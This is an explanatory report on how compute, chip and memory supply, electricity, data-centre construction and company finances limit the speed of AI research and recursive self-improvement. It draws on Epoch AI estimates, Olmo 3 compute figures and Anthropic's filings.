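# How money, computing power, facilities and skilled staff limit the pace of AI research and self-improvement

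## What does AI research need?

AI research is the search for better ways to build AI models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. It needs skilled people, computing power (compute), data for the models to learn from, buildings with enough electricity to run the chips, and money to pay for all of these. Over the past two years, AI models have done a growing share of this research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the methods used to build their successors. Some researchers expect this to make progress extraordinarily fast, while others expect it to run into shortages that better ideas can't overcome. Judging between these views requires knowing what resources the research uses and which parts of it take the most time.

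### From an idea to a released model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more from a different mixture of web pages, textbooks and computer code. Having the idea takes only cognitive labour, the thinking part of research, whether a person or an AI system does it. Testing the idea requires code, and until recently people wrote nearly all such code. At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the model wrote a low single-digit percentage of new code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This change replaces human hours with inference compute, the compute that runs a finished model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues quote that figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*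 (2026) but found almost no data on what AI companies spend on inference for research.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. *LinMix* (2026), which studies how to mix training data from different sources, lists the computing time for each size of experiment. The team trained about 3,000 tiny models of 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each took 0.2 GPU-hours, or twelve minutes on one graphics chip. A model with 1 billion parameters took 233 GPU-hours, or about fifteen hours on sixteen chips, and one with 4 billion took 1,700, or a little over two days on thirty-two chips. A single run of the largest model used as much computing time as 8,500 runs of the smallest. The whole project used about 51,000 GPU-hours, a third of which went to preliminary work, failed jobs and other runs outside the published results.

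How long a run takes depends on the idea being tested. In *DeepLoop* (2026), a study of networks that pass text through the same layers several times, runs took 9 to 50 hours for the smaller of two model sizes and 12 to 77 hours for the larger. The exploratory runs left out of the paper used nearly twice as much compute as the reported ones.

Researchers test methods on progressively larger models because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. In an April 2026 project at Anthropic, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and did far better than two human researchers, using about $18,000 of compute. Their result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

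An idea that survives testing goes into a final training run along with many others. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the schedule for an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Pretraining, in which the model learns by predicting text, took roughly 47 of those days. Post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and reason through problems, took the other nine, and the team lost at least a day to an unstable cluster in the last stage alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses three months as a round figure for a new run, even at a company that already knows which innovation it wants to copy.

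Training compute is the compute used in that final run. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, including in trial models that nobody releases, and there is usually much more of it. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured 8.34 million GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 family and attributed 82% of them to development, which included trial settings, comparisons and failed runs. Development alone would keep a cluster of 1,024 chips busy for about nine months. For an earlier Olmo generation, the share was around half. They say it rose because every stage that developers add to training needs its own trials.

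Estimates of company spending show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. These estimates have wide error bars, and the rest of the spending covers basic research and generating training data as well as experiments. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) puts the final run of Moshi, a speech model, at less than 4% of the project's compute and failed experiments at 10%.

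Every step of AI research needs data, buildings and money. Olmo 3's first training phase used 5.5 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Models wrote part of the later training text, which took another 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer with weaker chips, so making up for a shortage of data can require more compute. Developing the Olmo 3 family of models used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Based on press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent roughly $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. Less than a third was left for salaries and everything else.

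### How researchers count the gains

If the new data mixture works, the next model reaches the same level of ability with less training compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. In one measure of progress, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also collect estimates of yearly progress, which are less settled. One puts progress in pretraining at threefold a year, while estimates for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold.

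Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A company that uses four times as many operations, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. A good idea can therefore substitute for chips that the company lacks in the final training run. But finding the idea also takes chips, which makes it harder to replace hardware with better methods.

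### What faster researchers can and cannot speed up

A research project might take twenty days, with ten spent thinking, coding and reading results, and ten spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI assistance made the researchers four times as fast, the ten days of work would shrink to two and a half, but the waiting would still take ten. The project would then take twelve and a half days, which is 1.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace, because the experiments would still take ten days. The factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's work is called the labour uplift. The median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff was four, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

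In general, if *w* is the share of time spent waiting and *u* is the labour uplift, the pace rises by a factor of 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*u*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent waiting | Pace with an uplift of 4 | Pace with an uplift of 10 | Pace with infinitely fast researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3× | 3.1× | 4× |
| 50% | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 75% | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.3× |

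Experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, meaning that a shortage of them limits output no matter how much the other inputs increase. Bottlenecks also move. As Claude produced more code, Anthropic found that human reviewers could not keep up. Computing power can also go unused. Denain and Wu note that research chips sit idle between experiments and after failed jobs, until they receive the next instruction.

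Two assumptions in this simple calculation matter a good deal. The first is that the team works on one project at a time. A real team can start a second project while the first is running, in which case the number of chips limits its pace more than elapsed time does. The second is that the number and size of the experiments are fixed. If better judgement cut the waiting from ten days to five, infinitely fast researchers would finish in five days and the pace would quadruple. People have long disagreed about how far thinking can cut the waiting.

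### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the case for very fast progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He considered only the ability to design and left out the resources that designing uses. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote the passage, reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input becomes a bottleneck.

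Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made this kind of objection in "Thinkism", a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He uses the word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argued that experiments on living cells take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism has its own speed, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He did expect AI to speed up science, but not overnight. Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, applied a similar argument to AI itself in a November 2017 essay, "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He argued that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. He later used science as his model in "Scientific Progress is Not Exponential", from AI Podcast Clips. Science, he said, takes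 exponentially more people and equipment but yields discoveries at a roughly constant rate, partly because scientists have already run the easy experiments. He called this an intuition and not a proof.

*Think Twice* (2013), a response to Kelly, argues that better thinking also reduces the need for experiments. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand, and could run them faster, more cheaply or side by side, starting with the most useful. The essay's historical examples include lenses, which are at least 2,700 years old and became common around 1280, centuries before anyone used a microscope to discover cells. Cases like this suggest that thought is sometimes the missing input, but examples picked in hindsight cannot show how often.

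In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, considers what would happen if AI researchers were sped up a thousandfold but had ordinary computers. He guesses that they would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, and that progress might then go 50 times faster instead of 1,000. By the formula above, a fifty-fold gain is possible only if waiting makes up about 2% of the original time, so Yudkowsky is in effect assuming that fast researchers could rearrange their work to avoid nearly all waiting.

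Kelly's examples apply only partly to AI research. Biologists must check a simulated cell against a living one, whereas a trained model is itself the thing under study, and more chips or more efficient code will shorten its training. Models have become good at making code more efficient. On a standard Anthropic test of how much a model can speed up a small training program, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, though Anthropic warns against reading this as a gain in real training. Chollet's objection is harder to answer, because researchers must still work up from small models to large ones, and pay to do so, however bright they are.

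### Scarcity, delay and acceleration

People who argue about these limits often treat three separate questions as one: whether an input is scarce now, whether its scarcity slows research, and whether it would stop an acceleration.

An input is scarce when companies want more of it than they can get or afford, but a shortage slows research only where work is waiting for that input. Morrison and colleagues report that during one stage of Olmo 3's post-training, the chips that updated the model spent about three-quarters of their time idle while other chips generated practice answers. The idle chips were H100s, which are expensive and wanted by developers everywhere, yet adding more of them to the updating job would have saved no time.

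A constraint can slow research without stopping its acceleration, which is a rise in the pace itself. A three-month training run delays every new generation of models, but if the work between runs gets quicker each year, the generations still come closer together. This can continue until the run takes up nearly the whole cycle, and better methods may shorten the run too. A company could also lose months to a chip shortage every year and still accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if it would last with no growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. Whether it would last depends on how strongly each improvement in AI contributes to the next.

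## How fast can computing power be added?

Running experiments on more chips is the most direct way to shorten the wait for them, but in 2026 even the richest companies could not get as many chips as they wanted. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Yet in June 2026 it agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI. It will pay $920 million a month, or more than $11 an hour for each chip, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026).

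Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents. A chip that does arithmetic two and a half times as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, counts as two and a half H100s. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. How quickly that number can rise depends on chip factories, memory makers, power plants and building sites.

### Making the chips

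TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. It schedules each new manufacturing process years ahead. It aims to start production with its next major process, which Nvidia's 2028 chips depend on, by 2028 and with the one after that by 2029.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. Other companies make it by stacking memory dies. Memory often limits how fast a trained model can run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. To produce each token, the rack must read all 500 gigabytes of the model from memory, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds. One reading can serve many users at once, but each user's text also takes up memory, and coding agents work with very long texts.

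Building up a supply of HBM from a low base takes years. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Chinese memory makers are expanding fast, but Epoch AI still expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much as Huawei in 2028.

Packaging joins the dies and the memory on an interposer, a sheet of silicon with dense copper wiring. A die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers place several side by side. TSMC's largest packages cover 5.5 times that area in 2026, and the company plans to reach 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. A larger package holds more dies and memory, but a fault in it wastes more of them.

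Most of the recent growth in computing power has come from stronger chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, only about 30% more than in 2025. Together, those chips would have as much computing power as 23 million H100s, which is more than the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Google's own chips, called TPUs, are also getting stronger. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom sold about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of the TPUs it sold doubled.

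Manufacturers then build the chips into servers and racks, which a data centre has to install and connect. In May 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months from receiving a chip to earning income from it. By late 2025 it took only weeks. When the total number of chips sold is growing fast, such delays mean that a larger share of them is not yet running. If all buyers took three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, and if they took six months, about 12 million were.

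### Electricity and construction

The largest AI sites need about a gigawatt of power, and new sites can wait a long time for a connection to the grid. Stargate is a $500 billion building programme by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investor SoftBank. Its seven US sites would together draw over 9 gigawatts, about as much as New York City at its summer peak. At least three will burn natural gas on site to avoid the wait for a grid connection. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), this probably saves time but raises the cost.

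xAI went further at Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, and installed large batteries beside the building. Few companies could copy this at the same scale. Solaris, which rents turbines to xAI, has committed about 1,140 megawatts to it, or 67% of its order book, according to the energy-data company Cleanview. A second customer of that size would have to look elsewhere or wait for new turbines.

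Construction takes at least as long as getting a power supply. Epoch AI found in November 2025 that large sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of building to reach one gigawatt. After the shell is finished, electricians, pipefitters and network technicians still have months of work to do. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes 150 days between a completed roof and the first working chips.

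Of these steps, electricity seems to limit American builders the most in late 2026, since they pay extra to avoid waiting for a grid connection, while chips can be running within weeks of delivery. In China, the biggest limit is memory.

### A gigawatt site in Texas

The first Stargate site, at Abilene in Texas, has eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs their progress from satellite images, permits and company statements. Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024. Oracle, which owns the chips, started delivering racks in June 2025, and the first building was fully running in late September, sixteen months after work began. It held about 50,000 Nvidia chips.

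The site had a head start on power because a 200-megawatt substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, could supply the first two buildings by itself. The second building opened in December 2025, but the larger substation for the rest of the site was still unfinished in January 2026.

Satellite images can make a building look ready months before it opens. The third and fourth buildings looked complete from above on 24 March 2026, and Epoch AI's April report on Stargate counted them as running. Oracle then announced that 200 megawatts were in operation, which matched the capacity of only the first two buildings. Epoch AI now dates the opening of the other two to late May.

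Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by 10 September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by 1 November. The whole site took 29 months. In November 2025, Epoch AI had expected the site to pass one gigawatt of total power in July 2026. Six buildings draw about 0.9 gigawatts, so the site probably passed one gigawatt about four months late.

The table compares Abilene with two sites that Epoch AI describes, *Colossus 2* and *Huawei Horinger* (a large Chinese site). The power figures cover only computing equipment, not cooling.

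| | Abilene, Texas | Colossus 2, Memphis | Horinger, Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2023 |
| First large group of chips running | September 2025 (16 months) | October 2025 (8 months) | June 2025 (20 months) |
| Date of the figures below | November 2026 (29 months) | June 2026 (under 16 months) | August 2026 (34 months) |
| Power for computing | 824 MW | 946 MW | 170 MW |
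| H100-equivalents | 1,019,000 | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 1,240 | about 1,180 | about 480 |
| Capital cost per H100-equivalent | about $31,000 | about $32,000 | about $79,000 |

Colossus 2 was built faster partly because xAI started with an existing building. If a company decided in December 2026 to build on empty land and matched Abilene's pace, it would have its first large group of chips in April 2028. Any sudden gain in computing power before then would have to come from sites already under construction or from somebody else's chips.

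### Local opposition

Local opposition can delay a project that has land, money and chips, and Epoch AI counts it among the risks to Stargate. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a small site, has banned future data centres, and residents oppose the Stargate site in Michigan.

When a plan to build a data center is dropped, the effect on the total supply of chips depends on whether builders find another site. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and moved that capacity to other locations. Microsoft then took up a 900-megawatt project next door. The change did not reduce the total supply of computing power, though a company that has to start again on new land can lose a year or more.

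### How quickly the total grows

Josh You and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that growth in chip sales had slowed. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales keep growing at that rate, total installed capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Part of the slowdown may be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

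Individual data centres have grown at a similar speed. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. Computing power has grown faster than electrical power because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

A leading company can add computing power faster than the world does by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. It could do so because the five AI developers with the most compute probably still used less than half of the world's total.

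AI companies can increase their computing power faster than the world total only until they hold most of it. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year. If the world total triples each year, they will hold about 80% of it after five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold each year, they will reach that share in about three. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world total. Faster growth would then require the chip industry to speed up, which would take an enormous rise in spending. AI would still progress, since chips would keep improving and companies could train new models on the hardware they had.

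### Competition from customers

Research must share this supply with paying users. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens, measured by the number that Google and other providers process, is growing about tenfold a year. For a model of fixed size, the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing only about 3.4-fold a year.

These estimates are very uncertain. Nvidia's latest chips could have produced up to 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if every request were short, but only 500 million if every request were as long as those in a demanding coding session. If all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. There was enough capacity for the short requests that made up most use, so whether there is a shortage depends largely on how fast people adopt coding agents.

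Better software can also get more tokens out of the same chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold figure is well above the earlier estimate of 3.4-fold but less than half the growth in demand.

AI companies have already had to ration computing power. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their usage limits sooner at peak hours. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million. The hourly price of an H100 chip on a one-year contract also rose, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although the chip was by then more than three years old. These price figures come from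 the research firm SemiAnalysis, as cited in *硅谷AI现状* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### How companies divide their chips

An AI company uses chips to serve customers, run experiments and do final training runs. Serving customers brings in money now, while an experiment may help only a later model or not help at all. Anthropic spent about 60% of its 2025 compute budget on research and training and 40% on serving customers, according to the estimates given earlier.

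Final runs take a small part of the research share. The 10% figure for OpenAI comes from Josh You's October 2025 estimate for Epoch AI. He started from reports of the company's total spending on computing in 2024, then estimated the cost of renting the chips for the final runs of the models that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The share for everything else is what was left. The conclusion does not depend on great precision, because if the final runs had cost twice as much, 80% would still have gone elsewhere.

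Researchers' own use of AI now competes with their experiments for computing power. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, it would grow 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace cannot last long, but even a few more doublings would take chips away from other work. Cunningham and colleagues treat experiment, inference and training compute as separate inputs, any of which could become the bottleneck.

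Growth in a company's total computing power is therefore only a rough guide to how much its researchers gain. If a company triples its chips in a year while the share used for customers rises from 40% to 60%, the computing power left for research only doubles.

At companies with other large businesses, the AI laboratory gets an even smaller share. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside companies as well as business users of Google's own models. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, shares the other half with systems such as video recommendation. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it is unclear whether DeepMind had more to use than OpenAI's 1.7 million. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its computing about evenly between advanced AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025.

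### Rationing among researchers

Even famous researchers can lose chips to another project. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing power in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) reported this in the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*. According to the Wallstreetcn article, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move chips to projects he considers important.

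The order of events does not prove that Shazeer left over chips, but the case shows how a team can run short of them even inside the company with the most AI computing power in the world. Management decides how many experiments such a team can run, and can change that number overnight.

Access to chips can also move quickly between companies. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Building an equivalent site would have taken a year or more. But the deal added no chips to the world's supply, and xAI gave up its first large data centre as part of it.

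### Small companies and universities

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out, but small customers get worse terms than they used to. Some cloud providers now ask start-ups to sign multi-year contracts, pay up to 30% in advance and find a guarantor.

University groups can still do a good deal of research on small models. A group that owns 64 H100s and runs them day and night could repeat the whole LinMix project on training data, which used 51,000 GPU-hours, in about five weeks. Renting the same chip time would cost about $120,000 at the March 2026 price. The Olmo 3 family used 8.34 million GPU-hours, which would take those 64 chips almost fifteen years and cost about $20 million to rent. The group could study how to mix data for a small model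 but could not check whether its answer holds for a large one.

### Chinese laboratories under export controls

US export controls have created a rough natural experiment by leaving many capable researchers in China with far fewer advanced chips. The controls also keep the best chip-making machines out of the country. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's, their combined computing power would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in.

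The Horinger site shows that better chips would help Huawei more than extra electricity or faster building would. It has about a fifth of Abilene's electrical power but only a twelfth of its computing power, and each H100-equivalent there cost two and a half times as much.

Chinese models trail by much less than you might expect from these numbers. In October 2026, the best open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was the leading open model in May 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. It scored nearly as high as OpenAI's GPT-5 had the previous August.

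The gap is small partly because Chinese companies have more computing power than Huawei can make. US rules don't cap how much they can rent through the cloud, even on advanced Nvidia chips, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and nobody outside the cloud companies knows the total. Looser export rules would increase China's computing power further. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

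A seven-month gap also means a large difference in compute. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a model seven months behind has only about a fifth of the leader's.

The gap is good evidence that a company with fewer chips can follow closely, but weaker evidence that it could lead. Most research compute goes into finding out what works, and Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns this from the leaders can reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. Chinese laboratories can skip many experiments that have already failed at American companies. If the leaders had as few chips, they would have nobody ahead of them to learn from.

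## How long can spending keep growing?

AI companies can add computing power this quickly only while somebody pays for it. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, four of the largest owners of AI chips, expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. That would be almost triple the roughly $250 billion they invested in 2024, or growth of about 1.7-fold a year.

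That total is only a rough measure of world spending on AI infrastructure, because it includes some things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out Oracle, xAI and the Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July estimate of nearly $800 billion from the data company FactSet. That estimate includes some leases and customers' advance payments.

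### Where the money comes from

The four companies have paid for most of this out of their older businesses, which include advertising, online shopping and office software, but they now have little cash left over. Their combined free cash flow, the cash that remains after running costs and investments, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down 70% from the year before. In the third quarter alone, it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

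Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably invest $1 trillion in 2027. The increase of about $270 billion would be more than four times their remaining free cash flow, so they would have to earn much more, borrow, or sell shares. They are already borrowing more and selling more shares, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on their results.

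AI developers have no older business to draw on, so they rely on customers and on equity, the money investors pay for a share of the company. In November 2026, Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its first sale of shares to the public and another $26 billion from seven chip and cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). For comparison, all AI start-ups together raised $192.7 billion in 2025, according to Duke University's *Caution and Opportunity*. The seven companies included Google and Microsoft, which rent computing power to Anthropic, so some of their money will come back to them as rent.

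Another company often takes on the debt that pays for an AI developer's computing power. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging a loan of about $36 billion for a company set up to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. If Anthropic stopped paying the lease, how much the lenders got back would depend largely on what the chips were still worth. Broadcom, which sells the TPUs, was to support that value for the senior lenders, who would be repaid first.

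Adding these sums together would count some dollars twice, because the rent Anthropic pays Google helps fund Google's data centres. The investment budgets of the big four are a better guide to the annual total.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic is the best-documented AI developer because it had to publish its finances before it could sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the November filing that revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Three months before, the quarterly figure had been $11.6 billion, and in the third quarter of 2025 it was only $1.4 billion. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue in a year if it continued.

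Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mainly blamed short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion was also mostly an accounting entry, made because the company's notes that convert into shares had become more valuable.

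Customers already pay for much of the research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on producing tokens for customers (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its revenue of $16.3 billion covered both. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in all of 2025, so the annual rate of spending had more than quadrupled.

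Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still held $131 billion of it in reserve. That reserve matters because the company has made spending commitments.

### What the commitments require

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $70 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026 and about $448 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic must pay for a minimum amount of computing power even if it leaves the chips idle.

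Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than a sixth of its bills for the coming year.

By a rough calculation, if Anthropic's revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter until the end of 2030, the company would take in about $290 billion and owe $448 billion on contracts it has already signed. It could cover the gap of nearly $160 billion with the $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit it had at the end of September and the roughly $118 billion it raised in November. But that would leave only about $25 billion a year for salaries and everything else, with nothing for additional chips. If revenue fell by half, the reserves would run out before the end of 2030 even with no other costs.

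Anthropic may not have to pay about $214 billion of the commitments, because it can cancel them or because they depend on conditions that have not yet been met. Its contract with SpaceX runs until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also means SpaceX could take back the chips when Anthropic needs them most. If these exits were not enough, a company in trouble would have to cut staff, sell shares at a lower price or persuade its suppliers to accept less.

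A fall in demand might even help research for a while. The company would still have, and be paying for, the chips that customers had stopped using, so researchers could use them for experiments. The damage would come later, when the company could not afford its next round of contracts.

### From better models to more chips

In an economic feedback loop, a better model earns more money, which the company can spend on computing power to build a still better one. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that such loops already operate inside individual AI companies. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of producing tokens for customers rose only 2.35-fold, so each dollar spent on serving customers brought in about six times as much as a year earlier. Better models probably explain a good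 part of that increase, but it is impossible to tell from the accounts how much came instead from more efficient software or from customers who left a competitor.

Whether the loop speeds up by itself depends on how much compute improves capability and how much capability raises revenue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more training compute makes a model 0.4% more capable, and that each 1% of capability adds 2% to revenue. Then 1% more compute brings in 0.4 × 2 = 0.8% more revenue. If the company always spends the same share of its revenue on chips, its stock of chips will keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year, because revenue grows more slowly than the stock. If each 1% of capability added 3% to revenue instead, the product would be 1.2, which is above the dividing line of 1, so growth would accelerate.

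In the full model, training data and the software loop, in which AI improves its own methods, both strengthen the economic loop. Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone could therefore accelerate together. Cunningham and colleagues would need five more elasticities to test this, including how strongly revenue responds to capability. They leave the economic loop out of their main calculation, partly because they expect it to be slower.

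Turning revenue into more computing power is slower than improving software because it depends on customers, chip suppliers and builders. A company can use a better training method on every chip it owns as soon as the method passes its tests. To earn extra revenue, it must first wait for customers to adopt the new model and pay for it. It must then sign a contract for more chips and wait for a building to house them. At Abilene, the first building took sixteen months to open. A company can therefore complete several rounds of software improvement before revenue from a new model has paid for a working chip in a new building.

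The loop is also weaker for the whole industry than for one company. Anthropic can buy more chips without much effect on their price, and can take customers from OpenAI. When every developer tries this, chip prices rise, and some of the customers each company gains come from its competitors.

### Spending that rests on expectations

Investors can speed up the loop by funding construction before the revenue arrives. The pace of construction then depends on how much they expect a model to earn, which can change in a day.

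Investors rarely pay for a large expansion all at once. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are more likely to fund growth in steps, perhaps tenfold each time, and to check the returns before funding the next. At that rate, a thousandfold expansion would take three steps, each requiring time for construction and then for results. Longer waits would delay the evidence investors need to decide whether to continue.

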